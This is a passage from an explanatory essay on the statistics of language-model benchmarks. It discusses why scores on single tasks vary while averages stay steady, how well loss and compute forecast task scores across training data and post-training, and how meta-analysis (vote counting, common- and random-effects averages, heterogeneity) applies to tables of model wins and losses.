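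The average gains 20 points at each step, but only one task gains the same amount both times. The correlation between first and second gains is 0.28, so the first gain explains about 8% of the variation in the second. If the steps are twice as long and still centred on the medium model, the average again rises evenly, but the correlation becomes −0.72. At some step length in between, it is zero. One commenter who tried to work out the general case also found that the correlation could be positive or negative.

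Another commenter counted the possible paths through three stages: floundering, learning and levelled off. A clearly positive correlation required the medium-sized model to be in the learning stage, as it was on task C. If that stage covers a narrow range of model sizes compared with the gaps between published sizes, the medium-sized model will be in it on few tasks.

Vance's log-odds results don't fit this explanation well. In log-odds, a standard S-curve running from 0% to 100% becomes a straight line, so a task's gains would be equal for equal steps. Tasks with steeper curves would then gain more both times, and the correlation should be positive, but Vance found a correlation of zero. However, real curves don't run from 0% to 100%, because of guessing and faulty questions. Vance did subtract 14%, the lowest score of any model on any task, from the MMLU scores, but guessing on MMLU gives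 25%. Another commenter adjusted PaLM's scores for a floor and a ceiling and got a bit more predictive power, though it was "still confusingly low". Most likely, S-curves make gains uneven and noise hides much of the remaining pattern.

The steady average in the table also depends on the midpoints being spread out. If all five tasks had task C's midpoint, the average would be an S-curve as steep as each task's. Unsteady tasks can therefore produce a steady average, but only if they improve sharply at different points.

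### What averaging removes

Take V = s² = 36, so that true gains and measurement errors each have a standard deviation of 6 points. That is about the sampling error on a test of 70 questions. The variance of one task's measured gain is 36 + 72 = 108, and its standard deviation is √108, or 10.4 points. For the mean of n tasks with independent deviations, the standard deviation is:

√((V + 2s²) / n)

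With 60 tasks this is 10.4/√60, or 1.3 points.

Suppose a new model gains 5 points on average. If the gains follow a bell curve, the model will score lower than the old one on about 19 of the 60 tasks, but the chance that the average falls is about one in ten thousand. We should therefore expect a model that is modestly better overall to do worse on many individual tasks.

Forecasts of real models show the same effect, though less neatly. Heineman and colleagues used models with up to a billion parameters to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. Their prediction for the average of 30 tasks was off by 2.3% of the true value. For the 15 single tasks they list, the errors ranged from 0.2% to 38.6%, with a median of 5.3%. Four of the 15 had smaller errors than the 30-task average, so someone who has a low-noise test of the particular skill they care about may do better to forecast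 that test directly.

An average can also help predict its parts. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared ways of forecasting the best scores on six benchmarks from earlier data. Forecasting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 points. The error fell to 8.2 points when they first forecast a general capability score, a single number that captures most of what the benchmarks have in common, and then converted it into a score on each benchmark. But this extra step raised the error from 11.9 to 19.7 points when they started from computing power instead of release dates and used chatbot ratings as the general score. All of these errors are rough estimates because there were few leading models to test on.

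### What averaging leaves in

The figure of 1.3 points assumed that the tasks deviate independently. Now let c be the correlation between the deviations of any two tasks. The variance of the mean becomes:

(V + 2s²) × (c + (1 − c)/n)

As n grows, the second term in the last bracket shrinks but c stays the same. If c is only 0.1, the standard deviation for 60 tasks is 3.5 points instead of 1.3, and adding more tasks can't bring it below 3.3. Those 60 tasks steady the average about as well as nine independent ones would.

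Averaging diluted the error across thirty varied tasks, but not across six similar mathematics tasks. Heineman and colleagues' prediction for the mathematics average was off by 46%, worse than for either of the two tasks they list separately (11.9% and 38.6%). This is probably because the small models could hardly solve any of the problems, so their results provided little information for fitting the curves on any of the tests, and the predictions were wrong on several at once.

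Human forecasts for 2025 are harder to read. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field and expecting rapid progress. These are the median forecasts and the best scores at the end of the year, in percent:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88 | 80.9 | −7.1 |
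| Cybench (security competitions) | 62 | 82 | +20 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60 | 72.6 | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40 | 40.7 | +0.7 |

The forecasts missed by an average of 10.1 points, ignoring direction. Because the overestimate partly offsets the underestimates, the forecasts were only 6.6 points too low on average. Four independent misses of this size would typically average out to about 6 points in one direction or the other even if the forecasters had no tendency toward caution, so we can't tell from the table whether they were too cautious overall.

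In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues had made statistical forecasts for two of the same benchmarks, expecting the best systems to reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench by January 2026. Their SWE-bench Verified forecast was also too high, by 6 points, and their Cybench forecast was also too low, by 16. Two quite different methods erred in the same directions, which suggests that much of the error came from the benchmarks themselves. Faulty tests may have held down scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted this, citing error rates of 5 to 10%, but OpenAI's later audit found a higher rate.

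The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 is a clearer example of a shared deviation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that extending the capability trend in a straight line from that month would have given a forecast slightly too low for the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier in that period was a reasoning model. The new training method raised scores on many benchmarks together, so the errors did not cancel out. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would have narrowed the forecast's margin of error without correcting the underestimate.

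## How far does a falling loss settle results on particular tasks?

Average scores are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks, and loss follows the smoothest curve of all. One way to predict how the next model will do on a particular exam is therefore to forecast its loss and then convert that into a score. The conversion is the harder part, and researchers disagree about how often it works, partly because they have tested different steps of it.

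### From a probability to a score

To mark a multiple-choice question with four answers, a tester usually looks at the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. All four probabilities can be small, because the model also assigns probability to other continuations. The tester treats the most probable of the four as the model's choice and marks it right or wrong.

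Here are three models of increasing size on one invented question:

| Model | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | Other two wrong answers | Penalty for the right answer | Right answer's share of the four | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 each | 3.91 | 29% | 0 |
| Medium | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 each | 3.22 | 36% | 0 |
| Large | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 each | 2.53 | 50% | 1 |

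The medium model gives the right answer twice the probability that the small model does, which lowers its penalty by 0.69 nats. It still picks a wrong answer because that answer also became more probable. The large model doubles the right answer's probability again and gets the question right. But if the strongest wrong answer had risen to 0.09 instead of 0.06, the large model would have failed with the same penalty of 2.53. The score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which don't affect the penalty.

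Wrong answers commonly gain probability too. A model that identifies the answer to a question as the name of a river will raise the probability of every river among the options, including the wrong ones.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much predictability is lost at each step from log-probabilities to right-or-wrong scores. Using five families of open models and about a dozen benchmarks, they correlated the models' results on each question with the computing power used to train them. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a rank correlation above 0.75 with computing power on about 90% of questions. When the researchers instead used the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed options,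 only 40% of questions passed that mark. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

Part of that last drop is unavoidable. Suppose every model below a certain size misses a question and every model above it gets it right. Size then predicts the result perfectly, but because the score has only two values, its rank correlation with size can't exceed about 0.87. If only the largest tenth of the models succeed, it is about 0.52. Two-valued scoring can't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, which happens while the results are still continuous. That fall comes from the wrong answers, whose probability could differ by orders of magnitude between cases where the right answer's probability was the same.

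Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't average out over a benchmark, because a shift of probability between two wrong answers matters only when one of them is close in probability to the right answer. They are right that nobody can calculate a benchmark's accuracy from the average probability of its right answers. But if the fluctuations are mostly independent from one question to the next, accuracy over a thousand questions can still rise smoothly. A forecaster can then fit a curve to accuracy without predicting the result on any single question.

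### Jumps and declines

GPT-3's sudden success at addition was an early case of what researchers in 2022 called emergence, where models below a certain size score near chance and larger ones do well. A year later, others documented inverse scaling, where scores fall as models grow. On some tasks, the scores recover as models grow further.

Some sudden jumps in benchmark results come from the scoring rule. Suppose a sum takes ten steps and an answer counts only if all ten are right. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets 80% of steps right solves about 11% of the sums. At 95% of steps right it solves about 60%, and at 99% about 90%. The model appears to learn arithmetic suddenly, even though its accuracy on each step improves gradually. A scoring rule that gave partial credit would remove that jump.

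Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) point out in the short history of the subject in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that not every jump disappears so easily. More recently, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. In models with 8 billion parameters, even the simplest version of this skill only began to appear after a trillion training tokens, although loss would have been falling the whole time.

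### How often a task follows the trend

Lourie and colleagues also measured how common such surprises are. They checked whether scores on 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues followed a straight line against a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, did so closely. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated, or showed no trend.

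A close straight-line fit is a demanding standard. A task fails it if performance stays near chance and then rises along an S-shaped curve, even though that curve could describe the full range of results well. The failure still matters for forecasting, because someone who has only the flat part of the curve can't tell when the rise will begin.

The same paper found that small changes in set-up could alter the trend. In one comparison, some models were trained on C4, a large collection of web text, and others on a different collection called RedPajama. When the researchers measured loss on C4, the two groups fell on the same curve for HellaSwag, a test about everyday events. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed to do much better for their loss, although the models and their scores were the same. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing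 the text used to measure loss reversed which group looked better.

Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that Gadre's group and a second project had both used, and found that three showed different trends between the two. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in the other set, possibly because Gadre's group had offered fewer answer choices. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves had different shapes and amounts of noise. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in Gadre's results, but the second project's models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal one, so this difference is weak evidence that the trend is unreliable.

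Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, came to a much more hopeful conclusion. They skipped loss and predicted accuracy directly from the training budget:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. C is computing power, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in C roughly halves −ln(Q). A model family that starts at 2% would then rise to 14%, 37%, 61%, 78% and 88%, so the formula produces an S-shaped curve.

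The Apple researchers trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the formula to the runs that used less compute, then predicted runs that used up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The formula's predictions were off by an average of 2.0% of the true score. Two-stage methods, which first predict the loss on correct answers and then convert it into accuracy, were off by 6.4% and 6.7%. In a separate breakdown by benchmark, the direct method's average error was higher, at 4.7%, and ranged from about 0.5% on SciQ, a science quiz, to 13.4% on LBPP, a programming test.

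Accuracy on the tasks was predictable, but predicting the loss first and then accuracy from the loss made the prediction worse. The researchers' explanation is that errors in the first stage feed into the second. The loss was closely related to accuracy, so the two-stage method may be adequate for understanding why a score rose but poor for forecasting it.

The result also has conditions. All the models in the main experiment learned from the same mixture of text, and the researchers left out of the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. That removes the flat part of the curve, which caused problems for many of the tasks in the 39% study. The researchers also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7.

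The way questions are posed may also contribute to the disagreement. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tried three formats for MMLU questions. When the model had to give the letter of an answer, its best accuracy was 82.0%, but computing power explained only 28% of the variation in its loss on the test. When it had to continue with the text of the answer without seeing the options, computing power explained 68% of the variation, but the best accuracy fell to 57.7%. When the options were listed and the letter and text were scored together, computing power explained 61% and accuracy reached 81.3%.

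People had often cited MMLU as a test with unpredictable jumps, but scores improved smoothly with the combined format. Held and colleagues conclude that evaluation choices explain most of the conflict between earlier studies. Their evidence is strong on MMLU, but it can't explain CoQA, where the ranking flipped when only the text used to measure loss changed.

### What the training text changes

The first step in converting loss to a multiple-choice score is to get from loss on general text to loss on the right answers. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied this step using over 6,000 saved versions of models. They changed one thing at a time, including the network's design and size, how it splits text into tokens, and its training text. Only changing the training text made a large difference to the relationship between the two losses.

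These three models have the same design (Mamba, an alternative to the transformer), the same 421 million parameters and about the same 8 billion tokens of training. All the figures are losses, so lower is better:

| Training text | General text, average | Right answers, average | Right answers, MMLU | Right answers, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
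| C4 (general web pages) | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |

The first two models are almost equal at predicting general text, but the one trained on educational pages is far better at predicting right answers on MMLU and slightly worse on HellaSwag. The third has the lowest loss on general text but is much worse than the first on every task in the table. A count of wins and losses between these models would mostly reflect differences in their training data.

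Changing the network design had far less effect than changing the training data. When trained on C4, a transformer had an average loss of 4.78 on right answers and Mamba had 4.75. Among models of about this size, the largest such gap was 0.16, on FineWeb-Edu, while the gap between FineWeb-Edu and C4 was 0.87.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the penalty on right answers, so their finding doesn't extend to accuracy. One of their Mamba models never got above chance on ARC-Challenge, even though its penalty there followed the fitted curve. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) plotted accuracy against loss for two versions of the transformer trained on the same text. On several tasks, the results for both versions fell on a common line. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). They had to choose tasks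 easy enough for models of at most 134 million parameters, so the evidence doesn't cover tasks that only large models can do.

Lead author Nicholas Lourie also led the 39% study, and the two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. The 2026 paper still accepts that nobody can reliably forecast scores on many tasks, but argues that a researcher comparing two designs doesn't need to. If equal loss means equal ability, the design that reaches a given loss with less compute is better, whatever score that loss produces on a particular task. The paper acknowledges that this argument fails when the training text changes.

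Most comparisons people care about are between models trained on different data, which makes loss a less reliable guide to their results on particular tasks. GPT-3's eight sizes shared their training data, so their loss curve was a fair guide to the effect of extra size. But two models from rival companies can have similar losses and quite different strengths.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, tried to measure how much such differences matter among real models. They collected 92 open models, none with post-training, and predicted each one's benchmark scores in two ways. One predictor knew only the number of parameters and training tokens. The other could also use features of the network and the training text, such as the share of computer code. These are the average errors, in percentage points:

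| Benchmark | Guessing the median model's score | Size and tokens only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (five examples) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

Model size and the number of training tokens predict scores well on MMLU and HellaSwag, but much less well on programming. Adding the extra features reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%. On ANLI, where most sizes of GPT-3 had scored close to chance, both predictors did worse than guessing the median. Models with more code in their training text tended to do better at programming and worse at language tasks, and the best compromise was about 15 to 25% code.

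These are correlations across models that differ in many ways at once, so they can't prove that a particular feature caused a gain. The predictor also interpolates between existing models and doesn't extrapolate to larger ones. Still, its error is 3 or 4 points even on the best-behaved tests, so two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, can easily differ by that much without either being off the trend.

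Skills can also improve at different rates within one family of models. Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, and tracked the ratio between losses on different kinds of material. With one collection, loss on MMLU's humanities questions started 29% higher than on science and mathematics, but the gap shrank to under 5% with a hundred times more computing power. Among regional varieties of English, the gap between Canadian and American English narrowed, while Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind, although the models improved at all four. Varieties with more English speakers online tended to improve faster (the correlation across ten varieties was 0.82 to 0.84).

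Each variety's loss followed its own smooth curve, so a developer who measured them separately could have forecast which gaps would widen. The average loss would not have shown these gaps.

### Post-training

All the studies of loss so far cover only pre-training, as does the scaling-law formula, so they don't measure what post-training adds or takes away.

Two models with the same pre-training loss can score very differently on particular tasks. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) compares two versions of one pre-trained model, both fine-tuned on worked solutions, where the second received twice as much fine-tuning as the first. The extra training raised the model's average score in mathematics from 34.5% to 48.1% and in science from 20.9% to 40.7%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 44.0% to 32.7%.

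The type of post-training also affects results on particular tasks. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that fine-tuning models for mathematics lowered their average score on six non-mathematical benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left those scores essentially unchanged.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 models to estimate what score a developer could hope to reach from a given pre-training budget with the post-training methods of the time. For each of six benchmarks, they used models from one period to fit an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below, then tested the curve on models from the next period.

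On four benchmarks, the share of new models scoring below the curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. This is weak evidence that the curve is accurate, because a curve set far too high would have every new model below it and would also miss by only 2 points. A second measure, which penalises a curve for being too high, was about 21% better on average for the curve than for a flat line that ignored computing power. The computing budget is therefore informative but leaves a lot unexplained. The curve also estimates only what the best models achieve, and an individual model can score well below it.

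The main exception was a set of difficult mathematics problems, where later models kept scoring above the curve. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on those problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. These gains can't all be attributed to post-training, since newer models of the same size may also have had more or better training text. But models without post-training were close to the curve on MMLU-Pro and far below it on mathematics, which suggests that post-training improves some skills much more than others.

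None of this makes pre-training loss irrelevant. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning. When they held the computing power for reinforcement learning fixed, the rank correlation between pre-training loss and the final score was between −0.93 and −0.99. Loss predicted the scores after a lot of reinforcement learning better than it predicted the scores before any. Their fitted law has two parts:

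score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the pre-training loss, C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, C₀ is a fixed reference amount, and g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C. A lower loss raises the first term, and g tends to be larger for models that saw more data in pre-training. If g is 8 points, a model given a hundred times more computing power for reinforcement learning will score 16 points higher than another with the same loss and the same g. Loss is therefore an excellent guide to task scores when models have had the same post-training, but a poor one when the reader doesn't know how much post-training each model had.

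A language model with a billion parameters showed a similar pattern in mathematics, though the researchers tested only one size. In chess, they also trained the models on the kind of puzzle they used for the test. Developers of general-purpose models have to choose which skills to train, and that training may have a small or negative effect on other skills.

Several other results also indicate that post-training depends on abilities the model gained in pre-training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that models more likely to solve a problem within several attempts before reinforcement learning also did better after it. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, models that had seen worked reasoning during pre-training still led by about 19% on average after all the later training stages, and doubling the fine-tuning of the other models didn't close the gap. *Physics of Language Models* found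 that fine-tuning couldn't add missing basic skills unless it went on for about as long as pre-training.

A model with lower loss isn't always a better foundation for post-training. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports that mixing ordinary pre-training text into a later stage of training lowered the loss on general text and slightly improved most general benchmark results, but reduced reasoning accuracy in most comparisons. The model that led on the main reasoning test before reinforcement learning was behind the best of the others afterwards, so the earlier scores were misleading too.

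### What a fair test would need

The optimistic and pessimistic studies have mostly addressed different questions. Krajewski and colleagues asked whether a developer with a fixed recipe can forecast how a somewhat larger model will do on tasks that its smaller models have begun to learn. The 39% study tested whether a simple trend holds across a long list of tasks and survives a change of set-up. The developer's forecasts could well succeed even if no simple trend holds that broadly.

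A fair comparison would require choosing the tasks, the wording of the questions and the forecasting method before seeing any results from the large models. The tasks should include some on which small models score near chance. Forecasters could decline to predict those, since a method can look unreliable if it has to predict from a flat line. But the results would have to include how often they declined, because a method can also look accurate by leaving out the hard cases.

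The small models would also need careful tuning. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues couldn't see a usable scaling law even for loss when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. The law became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Some of the irregular trends in older studies may come from badly tuned small models, although nobody has rerun those studies to check.

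The large models would need repeat runs, because two runs of the same recipe get different scores. *DataDecide* (2025), the source of the second set of results in the 39% study, trained 1,050 models on 25 mixtures of text, with three random starts each. At a billion parameters, the standard deviation between repeat runs reached 2 percentage points for some mixtures. With that much noise, even a perfect forecast of the average score would miss a single run by about 1.6 points. Krajewski and colleagues' average error was 1.5 or 2.0 points, depending on the comparison, so their forecasts may have little room to improve on the tasks they chose.

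The test should then change one thing at a time, first the training text and then the post-training. If forecasts stayed accurate on most of the 46 tasks while the training text was fixed, the low figure of 39% would seem to result from the set-up and the strict standard. If they were accurate only on tasks where small models were already well above chance, the choice of tasks and runs would explain much of the optimistic result. Krajewski and colleagues' second experiment gives some reason to expect the second outcome. They trained another set of models on C4 alone, and scores rose more than 10 points above chance on only eight of the 12 benchmarks. The formula fitted those eight well, but there was no usable signal to fit on mathematics and programming.

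## What would a meta-analysis make of a table of wins and losses?

Medical researchers often have to judge a drug from several trials, some favourable and some not. They usually use meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies. The same arithmetic works on a table of benchmark results if each benchmark counts as a study and the new model's lead over an older model counts as the effect. In *Research Synthesis as a Scientific Process*, Cooper and Hedges cite Thomas Taveggia's 1974 idea that seemingly contradictory findings may all belong to one distribution, some from its positive side and some from its negative side. A reader of a mixed table would then try to estimate the centre and width of that distribution.

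### Counting wins

Many readers count wins, which statisticians call vote counting. People do it without noticing when they write that a model improved on seven tests out of ten. Saying that GPT-3 set five records on 35 tests is also vote counting.

In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) distinguish two ways of counting wins. One counts every win, however small. They accept this method when only the direction of each result is available, but it ignores each result's size and precision. A model that wins four tests by 15 points and loses two by one point gets the same count as a model that wins four by one point and loses two by 15.

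The other version counts only statistically significant wins, meaning wins too large to put down to chance. McKenzie and Brennan call this unacceptable, even though it sounds more careful. A real lead can easily fail to reach significance in a small test, and this rule counts that result as evidence that there was no lead.

Suppose a new model really is better on every benchmark, but each benchmark is so small that it has only a 30% chance of showing a significant win. Someone who accepts the improvement only if most tests show a significant win will usually reject it, and more tests make the mistake more likely:

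| Number of tests | Chance that most show a significant win | Expected average lead, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 3.2 |
| 15 | 5% | 5.6 |
| 25 | 2% | 7.2 |

A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a lead of about two standard errors is the usual threshold for significance. Averaging the leads would probably detect the improvement with five tests and almost certainly with 15. Viechtbauer (2016) credits the discovery of this flaw in vote counting to Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin, who published a paper on the method in 1980 and a book on meta-analysis in 1985.

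Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, advise relying on vote counts alone only when no study gives enough information to estimate the size of the effect. Benchmark tables nearly always give enough, because readers can calculate one model's lead over another and a rough standard error from the two percentages and the number of questions.

### The error in a single score

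Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set that its makers could have written. If a model gets a share p of n unrelated questions right, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 50% on 164 questions, the size of the programming test HumanEval, has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 42% to 58%.

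The lead of model A over model B has this standard error:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across questions. It is zero if they answered different questions and usually positive if they answered the same ones, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. If two models each score about 80% on 400 questions, each score has a standard error of 2 points. A five-point lead is then not significant if r is zero, because the standard error of the lead is 2.8 points, but it is significant if r is 0.5, which lowers that standard error to 2 points. Miller therefore recommends comparing models question by question, which a reader can't do from a table of final scores. For three or more models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a repeated-measures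 analysis of variance, which reduces to Miller's paired test for two.

Miller illustrates the problem with two fictional models. Galleon beats Dreadnought by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, but loses by 3.1 points on HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, which has school mathematics questions in several languages. A vote count favours Dreadnought by two to one. But the standard errors of the three differences are 0.7, 2.1 and 1.7 points, so only Galleon's win is statistically significant.

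The simple formula can make a benchmark look far more precise than it is. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are translations of 250, and a model that can't solve a problem in one language will often fail it in the others. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for these groups of related questions raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34, which means DROP is about as precise as a test of 1,000 unrelated questions.

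A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so averaging several attempts at each question reduces noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a typical paired comparison on a small test at about 4 points with one attempt and 1 to 2 points with averaging. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas become unreliable below a few hundred questions. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) checked how often small samples of large benchmarks ranked two models in the same order as the full benchmark. For 51% of comparisons between models with 8 billion parameters, samples of 25 MMLU-Pro questions gave the right order less than 80% of the time, which was the study's minimum standard. Ranking similar models reliably often took 250 questions.

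### Six benchmarks, four wins and two losses

Here is an invented comparison between an old model and a new one:

| Benchmark | Old model | New model | Lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.0% | 64.6% | +0.6 |
| Mathematics | 70.0% | 79.4% | +0.5 |
| Science | 40.0% | 49.9% | +0.4 |
| Web browsing | 30.0% | 36.6% | +0.3 |
| Reading | 80.0% | 78.4% | −0.1 |
| Translation | 60.0% | 55.1% | −0.2 |

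Each lead has a standard error of 0.1, which is about what 800 questions would give if both models scored near 50% and their answers were not paired by question. The leads are in log-odds because differences in percentage points get squeezed near 0% and 100%. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, reports that in medicine, ratios of odds or risks tend to be more consistent across trials than differences in percentage points.

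If wins and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as four to two would turn up 69% of the time (sign test, p = 0.69), so the count is no evidence that the new model wins more often than it loses. It is hardly evidence that wins and losses are equally likely either, because six benchmarks are too few to detect most differences. Even five wins and one loss would give p = 0.22, and only a six-to-zero split would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

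**The common-effect average.** The simplest meta-analysis assumes that the true lead is the same on every benchmark. It gives each result y a weight w = 1/SE², so that precise results count for more:

M = Σ(w × y) / Σw

standard error of M = 1/√Σw

Every weight here is 100, so M is the plain average, 0.25, with a standard error of 0.041 and a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.33. If the true lead is the same on every benchmark, the new model is clearly better, by enough to raise a score of 50% to 56%.

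**Q.** The next step is to check whether sampling error alone could have scattered the results this widely:

Q = Σ w × (y − M)² = 53.5

If the true lead were the same on all k = 6 benchmarks, Q would average k − 1 = 5, and a value as high as 53.5 would occur less than once in a billion tries. The new model's lead therefore varies from benchmark to benchmark, but this doesn't show that the model is worse at anything. Adding 0.5 to every lead in the table would turn both losses into wins and leave Q at 53.5.

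**I².** This is the share of the visible variation that comes from real differences and not from sampling error:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 91%

Deeks and colleagues describe an I² of 75% to 100% as considerable heterogeneity, but they warn against fixed thresholds. I² also depends on how precise the tests are. If each benchmark had four times as many questions and gave the same six results, I² would rise to 98%, though the leads would be no further apart.

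**The between-benchmark variance, t².** To find out how far apart the true leads are, an analyst needs a quantity in the units of the leads themselves. The simplest estimate comes from a method that Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published in 1986:

t² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 48.5/500 = 0.097

The estimated variance, t², is 0.097, so t, the estimated standard deviation of the true leads around their average, is 0.31. If the true leads follow a bell curve, the new model would be truly ahead on about 79% of similar benchmarks. Deeks and colleagues note that newer methods generally estimate t² better, but the one they now use by default gives the same value here because all six standard errors are equal.

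**The random-effects average.** A random-effects model assumes that each benchmark has its own true lead, drawn from a distribution whose average and spread the analyst wants to estimate. Cochrane's training slides give the new weight as 1/(SE² + t²). The average is still 0.25, but its standard error grows to 0.134 and the 95% interval becomes −0.01 to 0.51. The new model is probably better on average over benchmarks like these six, but the evidence falls just short of the usual standard. Only adding benchmarks would shrink the standard error much, because even tests long enough to remove all sampling error would leave it at 0.127.

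**The prediction interval.** This is the range in which the true lead on a new, similar benchmark would be expected to fall:

M ± m × √(t² + SE(M)²)

The multiplier m comes from the t-distribution, which allows for small samples. With k − 2 = 4 degrees of freedom, m is 2.78 and the interval runs from −0.69 to 1.19. Deeks and colleagues now give a formula that uses k − 1, which narrows the interval to −0.62 to 1.12. With either formula, the new model could easily do worse than the old one on the next benchmark. If the old model scored 50% on it, the new model's true score could be anywhere from about a third to about three-quarters.

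### Choosing between the two averages

The interval of 0.17 to 0.33 is still useful, even though Q seems to undermine it. According to Deeks and colleagues, some statisticians read a common-effect average as a summary of the studies in hand, without assuming that the studies share one true effect. A company whose work consists of these six tasks in equal parts can be confident that the new model is better for it overall. Most arguments about how capable models are becoming concern benchmarks of this kind in general. Those arguments need the random-effects interval, which is based on only six examples.

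Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, examined 44 Cochrane medical reviews that used random effects and found that none correctly described the result as an average over differing effects. They also recalculated a review of 12 trials of hospital rehabilitation for elderly patients. Rehabilitation multiplied the odds of improvement by 1.36 on average, with a confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.71. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in a new setting, ran from 0.70 to 2.64, so rehabilitation helped on average but might not help in a particular hospital.

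The choice of meta-analytic model can change which language model comes out ahead. Combining Miller's three fictional results with a common effect puts Galleon ahead by 1.3 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.5. With random effects, Galleon is behind by 0.8, with an interval from −5.0 to 3.4. MATH has by far the smallest standard error, so it gets 78% of the weight in the first calculation. It gets only 39% in the second, because a large t² limits how much extra weight a benchmark can get for being precise. Q is 12.9, where chance alone would average 2, so the two losses are good evidence that Galleon's lead on MATH doesn't carry over to the other tests, although neither loss was significant separately.

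Deeks and colleagues advise against using a test for heterogeneity to choose which average to use. They also caution that an average may mislead when results point in opposite directions, and that the ordinary random-effects interval tends to be too narrow with few studies. For the invented table, a common correction for the uncertainty in t² gives a wider interval, from −0.09 to 0.59.

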